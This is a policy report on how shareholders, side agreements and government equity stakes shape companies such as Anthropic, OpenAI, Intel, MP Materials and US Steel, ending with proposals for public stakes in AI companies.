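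Directors of an ordinary company can do good, but they generally have to connect it to shareholders' long-term gain. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against Craigslist, a classified advertising website. Its controlling shareholders had adopted a defence against eBay, which owned about 28% of the company, and said they were protecting the site's culture of public service. The court found that this was not a sufficient reason for a defence that did not serve the company's value to its shareholders.

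The directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic don't have to show that a decision made for the public's benefit will be profitable. Delaying a new Anthropic model by a month for further tests might cost about $380 million in sales, on the assumptions in the previous section. The directors could accept that loss because they thought the tests made the model safer for the public. A court would generally protect their decision if they were properly informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

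The directors could also refuse under the same rule, for example by arguing that a month's delay would let a less careful competitor take their customers. Delaware law leaves the balancing to directors and gives members of the public no right to sue over it. Some shareholders can sue, and in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. The government would need about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offering price. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects most reasonable decisions by directors. Delaware courts have rarely had to apply the balancing rule, so its reach is uncertain.

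Anthropic's directors can consider the safety of people outside the company no matter who raises the concern, so a government official with a convincing warning could ask for the same delay as a shareholder, even if the government owned no shares. Owning shares might get the official a meeting sooner, but a large customer or a regulator could probably get one without them.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security matters, where they must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained this term without buying shares. They supervise charities, and they reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because a non-profit controlled the business. Under the terms they obtained, a committee of the foundation can also order safety measures, including a halt to a model's release.

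### What Microsoft got from OpenAI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. The investment gave it a claim on a limited amount of profit but no votes. Its contracts gave it much more, including exclusive status as OpenAI's cloud provider, the right to build OpenAI's models into its own products, and part of OpenAI's revenue.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over information, so its staff could examine terms that outsiders could not see. They found that the investors received shares or a part of the developers' revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some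 control and to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. Some investors also gained access to the developers' technology and to sensitive technical and business information.

FTC staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to change suppliers and could give the investors information that their competitors lacked. They did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law, nor did they measure what the developers would have done without the deals. OpenAI needed an enormous amount of computing power anyway, so a promise to spend investment money on it affected OpenAI's choice of supplier more than its activities.

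The exclusivity term probably limited OpenAI's use of other suppliers, judging by what happened after it ended. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right with a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and in October it gave that up too. AIStockWire later counted $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts at OpenAI, about $300 billion of them with Oracle. But OpenAI's needs had also outgrown what any one supplier could easily provide, so it might eventually have pushed for more freedom whatever the contract said.

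The CMA, the UK's merger regulator, examined the same partnership from December 2023 to March 2025. It considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and asked whether this had since grown into control. It decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for computing power. There was therefore no new merger for the CMA to review. The CMA also said its decision did not clear the partnership of possible competition concerns.

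The CMA had reached a different result in November 2024, when it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Google and Microsoft had both invested billions of dollars without getting votes, so the size of the investment does not explain the difference. Anthropic could buy computing power from Amazon as well as Google, while OpenAI had depended heavily on Microsoft for years. The comparison covers only two companies, but it suggests that an investor's influence depends more on whether the developer has other suppliers than on the size of the investor's stake.

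Microsoft's position has changed since both investigations. In the October 2025 restructuring, it exchanged its unusual profit rights for shares in the new public benefit corporation, which made it a more conventional shareholder. It also gave up some of its contractual influence over OpenAI's choice of suppliers. However, it kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

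### What Amazon and Google got from Anthropic

Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, it projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's and Google's shares have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but generally no votes. With only these shares, the two companies would have less formal power over Anthropic than a member of the public with one Class A share.

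Some shareholders without control also have large supply contracts with the company. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, but Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's computing services. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised at least $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and that it must pay all three companies even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total computing commitments in the amended filing at $895.4 billion, so these three contracts make up nearly a third. Anthropic can leave any of the three if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

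Google and Amazon also attached conditions to their funding of Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are. The conditions give Google and Amazon some leverage until they have paid in full.

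The effect of these agreements on what Anthropic does is harder to establish. Anthropic would have needed chips without them, and it has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX's AI business, a direct rival, which suggests that it buys from whoever has chips available. The clearest change is probably in its engineering. Anthropic made Amazon its main partner for training models and worked with it on Amazon's own chips, so some of its engineers spent time on hardware that few other developers used. Anthropic may well have wanted cheaper alternatives to Nvidia's chips anyway, but the deal at least made Amazon's more attractive and gave Amazon a demanding customer to help improve them.

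Amazon's shares in Anthropic may affect Amazon's conduct more than Anthropic's. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. With that much to gain, Amazon has a reason to keep Anthropic supplied with chips, even though the two companies sell competing models.

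Anthropic also relies on the cloud companies to reach customers. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their online marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. The marketplaces bill the customers and pass the money on after taking a fee. Anthropic could carry on much as before if Amazon sold all its Anthropic shares, but it would have to win back many of those customers itself if Amazon stopped selling Claude. Amazon's leverage is limited, because ending sales would lose it the fees and might send the customers to Google or Microsoft, which also sell Claude.

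### Do side agreements steer where shares do not?

These three investors' experience largely supports the claim that side agreements, rather than shares alone, change a developer's conduct. Non-voting shares could not have produced an exclusive supply arrangement, a licence to OpenAI's models or a $121.3 billion order. Each came from a contract that the investor could in principle have signed without owning any shares.

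Investors often bought shares in a developer and signed contracts with it as part of the same deal. A developer that was short of cash may have accepted a restrictive contract because the investor was also buying its shares, and refused the same contract from an ordinary supplier. The investment would then have secured the contract, even if the shares themselves carried few rights. A government could make the same kind of deal, but only while the developer needed its money.

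The evidence also comes almost entirely from commercial terms. The investors wanted customers for their data centres and models for their products. None of the published terms shows an investor using its position to make a developer delay a risky release or admit independent testers, and few investors would have had a commercial reason to try. Investors can evidently use side agreements to get a developer to change suppliers. It is much less certain that they could get it to accept slower research, since that could threaten its position against every rival.

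Governments could still borrow some of the methods. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13%. On $1 billion of notes, the difference is $40 million a year. A government that lent to a developer could set a similar penalty for failing an independent security audit. The penalty would apply from the first failure, and the government would not need shares or voting rights.

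### Investors and the events of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The non-profit's directors had full legal power to do this. Microsoft had no vote and reportedly learned of the decision just before the public did.

Three days later, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and was ready to take OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the staff stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the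 board. Microsoft then received an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

Altman's return to OpenAI is the strongest evidence that investors without votes can affect an AI company's most important decisions. No side agreement entitled Microsoft to bring him back, but its contracts made its offer to hire OpenAI's employees credible, because Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. A passive shareholder with the same financial interest could not have offered the staff somewhere to continue their work.

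Ownership also mattered because employees held a financial interest in OpenAI, and Thrive was offering to buy part of that interest. But many employees were also loyal to Altman or distrusted the board, so it is unknown how much the money influenced them. A government shareholder would find it hard to repeat what Microsoft did, because it would struggle to promise jobs to 700 highly paid researchers over a weekend. It also might not want to help employees overturn a decision by a board whose purpose was to put safety above profit.

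Investors later also pressed OpenAI to change its legal structure. In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline. It already wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, so the condition probably sped up the change more than it caused it.

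SoftBank's condition did not settle who would control the new company. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control over the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general could have opposed the restructuring in court, and OpenAI needed to finish it to be sure of the full investment.

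## What has the US government obtained from the stakes it has taken since 2025?

The US government has made a large paper profit on its Intel shares, and it used a veto to stop US Steel from idling part of a plant in Illinois. Most of its other stakes are too new to judge. Purchase guarantees, research contracts and the veto better explain why some companies have changed their plans than ordinary shares do. No court has yet decided whether the Commerce Department could lawfully take the Intel stake, and no budget document shows how much the stake has gained in value.

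### Size and spread

By early November 2026, Hillman had recorded 48 deals worth $30.3 billion, up from 30 deals worth $26.7 billion in July. The 18 newer deals added an average of about $200 million each. Intel accounts for $8.9 billion, nearly 30% of the total. The Commerce Department announced 29 of the deals, the Defense Department 13, the Development Finance Corporation (the government's development bank) six and the Energy Department two. These add up to 50 rather than 48, presumably because some deals involve two agencies.

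The holdings range from mines to a 35% stake in a company competing for oil business in Venezuela, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. When CFR reviewed the first 16 deals, nine were in critical minerals and half included debt as well as shares. In some deals the government has agreed to vote with management, while in others it can vote as it likes. It can also force the nuclear company Westinghouse to list its shares if the company's value passes $30 billion.

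### Intel

In August 2025 the government still owed Intel $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking. It had also promised $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the Commerce Department agreed to pay both sums in return for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The average price was $20.47 a share, which gave the government a total discount of about $1.9 billion from that day's closing price of $24.80.

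Intel may have had little choice but to accept the government's stake. Court papers made public in November 2026 include the warning that "rejection will have consequences". *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes the warning as part of the Commerce Department's push for the stake, while *Lawsuit reveals Trump’s alleged strong-arming of Intel* (Morales, 2026) attributes it to the president. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign.

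The government gave up most of the conditions attached to the grants. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the company no longer has to reach project milestones before it receives the money, share cash flow from projects that do better than expected, or follow workforce policies beyond those the law requires. It still can't spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding chipmaking in certain countries. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.9 billion on the projects, so some of the milestones may have mattered less by then. Even so, the Commerce Department has less say over Intel's factories as a shareholder than it had as a grant-maker.

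Intel announced at the time that the shares came with no board seat and no right to information. The Commerce Department must also vote for the board's nominees and proposals, with a few exceptions, such as a vote that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. This strengthens Intel's managers because, if every shareholder votes, opponents of the board now need about 55.5% of the votes that the government doesn't hold, instead of just over half.

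More than a third of the shares went into escrow, to be released as the government pays for Secure Enclave. If some of that money remains unpaid when the programme ends, for whatever reason, the Commerce Department gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free and Intel cancels the other half. This clause would give the government an odd financial incentive not to pay if Intel's shares fell below $40. They now trade far above that, and the government has agreed to pay on the programme's terms.

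The government's deal with Intel includes one term meant to affect what the company does, a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for Intel and other companies. At the late October 2026 share price of about $95, the government would pay $4.8 billion for nearly $23 billion of shares, largely at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. This gives Intel a strong reason to keep its majority. But days after the deal, Intel's finance chief said he expected the warrant to expire worthless because the company was unlikely to give up majority ownership, so the warrant may have prevented something Intel did not intend to do.

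The government did not use its stake in Intel to protect jobs. Job creation was one of the stated goals of the CHIPS Act, yet Mallaby said in his podcast with Patterson that Intel had lost about 15% of its workforce since the deal. Intel had announced cuts of about that size in July 2025, before the deal, so the stake did not cause them. Nothing in the terms Intel disclosed would have let the government stop them.

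The deal has gone very well financially. Fortune valued the Intel stake at $42 billion in July 2026. It later rose as high as $61 billion and fell back to about $41 billion by late October, according to 金融界. If the government had paid the grants as planned, it would own no Intel shares, so almost the whole $41 billion is a gain over that plan, or about $120 for each person in the United States. In exchange, the government gave up the conditions and its share of the cash flow.

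The public has not received any of this as cash. The Commerce Department could not sell its shares in the first year and can now sell them only in offerings to a wide range of buyers. Mallaby doubts it will sell them.

### MP Materials

MP Materials operates the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Manufacturers use rare earths to make powerful magnets for missiles, aircraft and electric motors, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In an analysis of the government's minerals deals, CFR warns that new producers could fail before they reach scale and that China could then tighten supply.

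In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of MP Materials preferred stock, which it can convert into ordinary shares at $30.03 each. It also received a warrant for more shares. CSIS puts the resulting stake at 15%, making the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the Pentagon's other commitments, which include a $150 million loan, up to $350 million more in preferred stock, a ten-year price floor for the company's main rare-earth product and a ten-year agreement to buy magnets from the new 10X factory.

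The price floor is $110 a kilogram. If the market price is $60, the government pays MP the other $50, or $50 million per thousand tonnes. A Chinese producer could still sell below MP's costs, but that would not bankrupt MP. The agreement to buy all of 10X's magnets protects MP from building the factory and finding no customers. With those promises in place, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion in financing for the factory.

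The MP deal is the best example of steering among the government's investments in companies. MP was already starting to make magnets at a smaller plant in Texas, so the government didn't choose its direction. But without the government, MP probably would not have built its 10X magnet plant this soon or on this scale. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) describes the deal as enabling a massive expansion in MP's magnet capacity.

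The price floor and the purchase agreement deserve most of the credit, and both would have worked the same way if the Pentagon had owned no shares. The $400 million helped pay for the expansion, but a larger loan could have done that too.

The shares did, in effect, give the public back part of the value of its own subsidy. A guaranteed price makes a company more valuable, and without a stake all of that value would go to its existing owners. MP's share price rose by about half, to roughly $45, on the day it announced the deal. At that price, the shares the Pentagon could get for its $400 million were worth about $600 million.

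It is too early to know whether the deal will deliver the magnets. CFR lists the expansion of MP's magnet production among the milestones to check in 2028.

### The US Steel golden share

In June 2025 Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion. One of his conditions was a golden share for the government, a single share that S&P Global identifies as Class G preferred stock. The government paid nothing for it and got it because the president could have blocked the sale on national security grounds.

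The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that US Steel needs Trump's written consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, reduce its capital investments, close production facilities before certain dates or make a significant purchase of a competing US business. Any such step without consent has no legal effect. These veto powers belong to Trump personally while he is president and then pass to the Commerce and Treasury departments.

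The government used this power within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City Works in Illinois and concentrate that work at plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that Trump would use the golden share to block the change. US Steel then said it would keep supplying slabs to the plant "indefinitely". *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (Associated Press, 2025) quotes a White House statement confirming the intervention.

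This is better evidence of influence than most deals provide, because US Steel announced a plan and then reversed it soon after an official threatened a veto. The company declined to discuss the White House's account. Others were also pressing it, including the steelworkers' union and the local congresswoman, Nikki Budzinski, but neither had the legal power to stop the plan. Transport Topics quotes a post in which Budzinski called the reversal a "hard-fought win."

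The public's gain is less clear. US Steel had said it would keep the plant's roughly 800 workers on the same pay, so the veto did not prevent immediate layoffs. The veto kept in use a steel plant that might have been hard to restart later, but it may also have made US Steel less efficient. In December 2025 US Steel said it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City because it expected more demand. That suggests the plant still had commercial value, though US Steel may also have wanted to please a president who holds a veto over it.

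The golden share may not have been essential. Nippon Steel had also signed a national security agreement with the government, and the union accused US Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of it. The government could perhaps have enforced that agreement in court. The golden share was faster, because the company could not legally act without the president's consent.

The veto lets the government hold US Steel to investments it has already promised, but the government can't use it to order a new mill. Protection for the Granite City plant ends in 2027, and for the company's other plants in 2035.

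The golden share also lets the president appoint a member of US Steel's board. In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as a director. Trump also authorised William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise other powers for him. Through Shapiro, the government can now learn of plans before the company announces them, which it could not count on when US Steel made its decision about Granite City.

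### The quantum computing companies

On 21 May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent with nine companies for $2.013 billion under the CHIPS Act. IBM was to receive $1 billion for a new company making chips for quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to tackle certain problems that ordinary computers cannot practically solve. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries was to receive $375 million for a factory with a similar purpose, six other companies up to $100 million each, and Diraq up to $38 million.

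The department spread the money across several competing designs, including ones based on trapped ions, single atoms and light, and assigned each company specific technical problems. It would take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company "to enhance the return for the U.S. taxpayer". By that account, the shares were meant to make money, and the department would direct the companies' work through the research agreements.

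Rigetti (2026) signed its final agreement in September. It will work on shrinking the electronics that read its chips, expanding its cooling capacity and making chips with more connections between their parts. Rigetti says the money will speed up its existing plans. If so, the government has brought the research forward, which a grant could also have done. IBM's factory could be a bigger change, since IBM set up a new subsidiary, Anderon, to run it, but it is hard to tell from outside whether IBM would have built one anyway.

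By mid-November the Commerce Department had signed final awards worth up to $1.875 billion with seven of the nine companies, according to Global Trade Alert's *United States of America* (2026). Infleqtion and Diraq still had only letters of intent. Most of the awards are two or three months old, so they can't yet have produced much research.

### Promoting a company and steering it

Suppose a minister phones ten hospitals and asks them to buy translation software from Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections. Larkspur sells more copies and its shares rise, but it makes the same product as before. The government has promoted Larkspur, but has steered it only if the extra sales also change what the company does for the public.

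Much of the government's help for Intel since the deal has been promotion. Mallaby, citing a New York Times report, says Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel the next time they needed chips. Lutnick was trying to influence Intel's potential customers, and the calls involved no demands on Intel itself.

Promoting Intel to customers could still steer the company. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might stop developing its next generation of chipmaking technology if it could not find a major outside customer. If one of Lutnick's calls brought in that customer, the government would have helped to preserve an American source of advanced chips. Showing this would require evidence that the call led to the order and that Intel would otherwise have stopped development. The customer might also be worse off, since CSIS judged that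 Intel was not yet competitive with its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

Chief executives would take Lutnick's calls even if the government owned no part of Intel, because a commerce secretary has influence over tariffs and export licences. But other companies know that owning a tenth of Intel gives the government a financial reason to keep helping the company.

By July 2026, Intel's shares had gained almost 400% since the deal, far more than an index of chipmakers' shares, so a general rise in the industry can't fully explain the gain. But the share price alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the government's support rather than from Intel's own products, new managers or customers. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake reflects a hope for similar help.

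| Company | What the government received | What the company did differently | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares and a conditional warrant | Nothing clearly traceable to the stake | None established |
| MP Materials | Preferred stock and a warrant, about 15% in all | Committed to a much larger magnet factory | Price floor and guaranteed purchases |
| US Steel | One golden share and a board seat | Kept supplying slabs to Granite City | Threat of a veto |
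| Quantum companies | Minority stakes | Agreed to specific research projects and factories | Research funding |

### Legal authority and the Intel lawsuit

The government used a different law for each kind of deal. The money for Intel and the quantum companies came from the CHIPS Act, which lets the Commerce Department give financial assistance but does not clearly address owning companies. The MP Materials deal was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support production of materials the military needs. The government got its US Steel share through the president's power to review foreign takeovers. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on such reviews, told S&P Global that it is "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

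Only the Development Finance Corporation has clear permission from Congress to buy shares. It received that power in 2018, which is why the Cato Institute leaves the corporation's investments out of its count. Congress intended the corporation mainly to finance projects in developing countries, and has since raised its investment ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion and widened its power to take stakes. Critics of the other deals can argue that Congress authorises shareholding explicitly when it wants to allow it.

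TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's directors and the Commerce Department. He filed the case in federal court in Delaware on 10 April 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The case falls under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions made without authority. According to Patterson, Paisner argues that a federal agency needs permission from Congress to become part-owner of a publicly traded company.

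Few other people could bring such a case. Federal courts usually dismiss suits by taxpayers who object only to how the government spends money. Paisner can claim a more direct loss because Intel issued new shares at a discount, which reduced the value of his own.

The government can reply that Congress let the Commerce Department set terms for CHIPS awards and that Intel's board accepted them. The court papers make the second point harder to argue, because Intel had already signed its grant contract in November 2024, and if officials later threatened it for refusing new terms, its acceptance looks less like an ordinary bargain. But whether officials pressured Intel is a separate question from whether the department had legal authority to take the stake.

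A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026, according to Stan. If Paisner wins, the court will find it hard to choose a remedy, because Intel has received most of the money, the government has released it from its old obligations, and the shares have more than quadrupled in value. Cancelling the government's shares would move about $41 billion from the public to Intel's other shareholders. When it signed, Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

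A ruling against the Commerce Department could also threaten the quantum stakes, which rely on a different part of the same act. It would have much less bearing on MP Materials or US Steel.

### Congress

Congress could settle the question for future deals. Patterson described a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act that would set rules for the government's shareholdings and, in effect, retroactively approve the existing ones. The bill was still pending when she spoke in July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

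Support for stakes crosses party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, voted against the CHIPS Act in 2022 partly because it gave money to profitable companies without getting shares in return. *Trump's $27.7 Billion Government Equity Stakes Draw Unexpected Interest From Progressive Democrats* (Scott, 2026) reports that more of the Democratic Party's left has since taken an interest in Trump's approach.

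Lawmakers may find it harder to agree on limits to government stakes than on permission to take them. Mallaby wants any law to prevent officials from using stakes to help the president's friends or family. A cryptocurrency bill in Congress includes a similar clause, which would bar the president, his family and members of Congress from holding certain interests in the industry. Patterson says the clause has stalled the bill.

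### What the public can find out

Intel is the best-documented holding because US law requires listed companies to disclose important agreements. Private companies, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, file nothing comparable. A Treasury spokesperson told Fortune that agencies report their stakes "in different ways" depending on the law behind each stake.

Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as spending and provide little means of recording what the shares are worth afterwards. Fortune found that no budget document records the Intel stake's rise from $8.9 billion to $42 billion. A member of Congress who wanted to know whether the whole portfolio had made or lost money would have to work it out from news reports, company filings and think-tank databases.

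Congress required much more oversight during the 2008 financial crisis. The bank rescue programme had its own inspector general, who reported every quarter, as well as a congressional oversight panel and regular audits. Even then, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what companies did with the money. No equivalent body oversees today's stakes as a whole.

The president's own investments make the lack of oversight more serious. Ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake helped lift the price. No one has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust. But Trump now stands to gain personally when his officials find Intel a customer.

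## What stakes in AI companies have been proposed, and would they carry any influence?

OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would take 50% of every large American AI company. A 5% stake would share some of OpenAI's gains with the public but give the government almost no say over what the company does, while the stakes in Sanders's bill would bring the government close to control. No shares had changed hands by late July 2026, and a transfer as large as the one OpenAI discussed had probably not happened by early November.

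### From a policy paper to a 5% offer

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, describes its policy ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth from AI. The fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. It could pay its returns directly to citizens, according to passages quoted by Futurism. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's initial money would come from.

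OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already gone further in private. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in early June that he had pitched a government shareholding to President Trump in early 2025 and had recently raised it again with senior officials. Companies would voluntarily give the government shares, and the returns might pay for a dividend to every household. NOTUS's sources did not know how a company could legally do this, and several warned that the deal might never happen.

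Trump confirmed the talks the next day. He described a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He also said he had spoken to all of the companies, which surprised some of the leading ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

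On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's offer to the Trump administration was a 5% stake, in a story also published as The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's latest funding round. OpenAI wanted other American AI companies to hand over similar stakes, but it was unclear whether any would. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Axios expected a deal to need an act of Congress, because the law the government used for its Intel stake covers chipmaking.

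*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) still described the OpenAI stake as under discussion on 22 July. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth more than the combined value of all the federal deals that the Council on Foreign Relations had recorded by early November, so the Council's total cannot have included such a stake at market value.

Since the summer, Anthropic has listed its shares, but OpenAI had not publicly filed to do the same by mid-November. Democrats also won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. They will then decide which bills on government stakes reach a vote, though Trump can veto any that pass.

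### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would require each AI company to pay a tax in newly issued shares, which a fund in the Treasury would hold. Sanders argues that the public should own half of these companies because they built their models from humanity's collective knowledge.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, has 1,000 shares and grows large enough to owe the tax. It would have to issue another 1,000 shares to the fund for free. The existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own only half of the company.

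Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would owe the fund more shares each time it issued new ones. If Larkspur later sold 100 shares to investors, or gave 100 to its staff, it would have to give the fund another 100. This would make raising money expensive. If investors paid $500,000 for new shares at a fair price, Larkspur would be worth $500,000 more, but the fund would own half of the increase, so the private owners would lose about $250,000. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and under this rule about $32.5 billion of that value would have gone to the fund.

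The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robots, or models trained with a very large amount of computing power. It would cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. No business outside AI could own part of an AI company, so Amazon could not simply keep its 14.7% of Anthropic.

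Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Trump has said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics, but he has spoken only of voluntary stakes.

### The terms compared

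OpenAI's April paper sets no target size, funding formula or governance structure for the fund, according to progress.org's summary, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The later talks publicly settled little beyond the 5% figure.

| | OpenAI's April paper | OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration | The Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up value | Undecided | Owners of the companies that volunteer | Owners of every large AI company |
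| How much | Undecided | 5% of OpenAI, and similar stakes in others | 50% of each company |
| Who holds the shares | A public wealth fund | Undecided; perhaps a fund or personal accounts | A fund in the Treasury |
| Votes | Not specified | None reported | Half of the votes in every class of shares |
| Board seats | Not specified | None reported | As many as the fund's votes can win |
| Side agreements | Not specified | None reported | None; the fund's powers come from the law |
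| Use of the proceeds | Payments to citizens | Perhaps payments to households | Payments to the public, and needs such as health care and housing |

OpenAI's existing shareholders, rather than Altman or the company itself, would bear most of the cost of a donation. If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, each shareholder would own a slightly smaller part of the company. At the percentages set in October 2025, Microsoft would give up about $11.5 billion of the $42.6 billion and the OpenAI Foundation about $11.1 billion, though later funding rounds have probably lowered both figures somewhat. About a quarter of the gift would therefore come from a charity that already has to use its wealth for a public purpose.

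### How much money the public would get

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. That is about $176 for each person in the United States. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each person would get about $9 a year. The 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $125 a person at the July valuation, or roughly $6 a year with the same payout rate.

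Mallaby estimated that a 5% government stake in the twelve largest US AI companies, divided among Americans under 18, would give each just under $20,000. There are about 73 million of them, so the twelve companies would have to be worth around $29 trillion together. Mallaby included Apple, which earns most of its money from phones and other devices. If only OpenAI and Anthropic gave up 5%, each child would get about $1,600. Mallaby thought that even $20,000 would not make up for the damage if AI badly reduced a young person's chances of finding work.

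The Sanders bill involves much larger sums. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calculates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% a year would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in the country. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But Congress would have to vote for the payments, and the fund would have to raise the cash.

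The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments. If the fund relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. At its offering price, Anthropic would have to pay about $75 billion a year, but its revenue is running at about $46 billion a year and it recently made an operating loss. In the early years, the fund would have to either sell shares, which would reduce its votes, or pay out much less than Sanders suggests.

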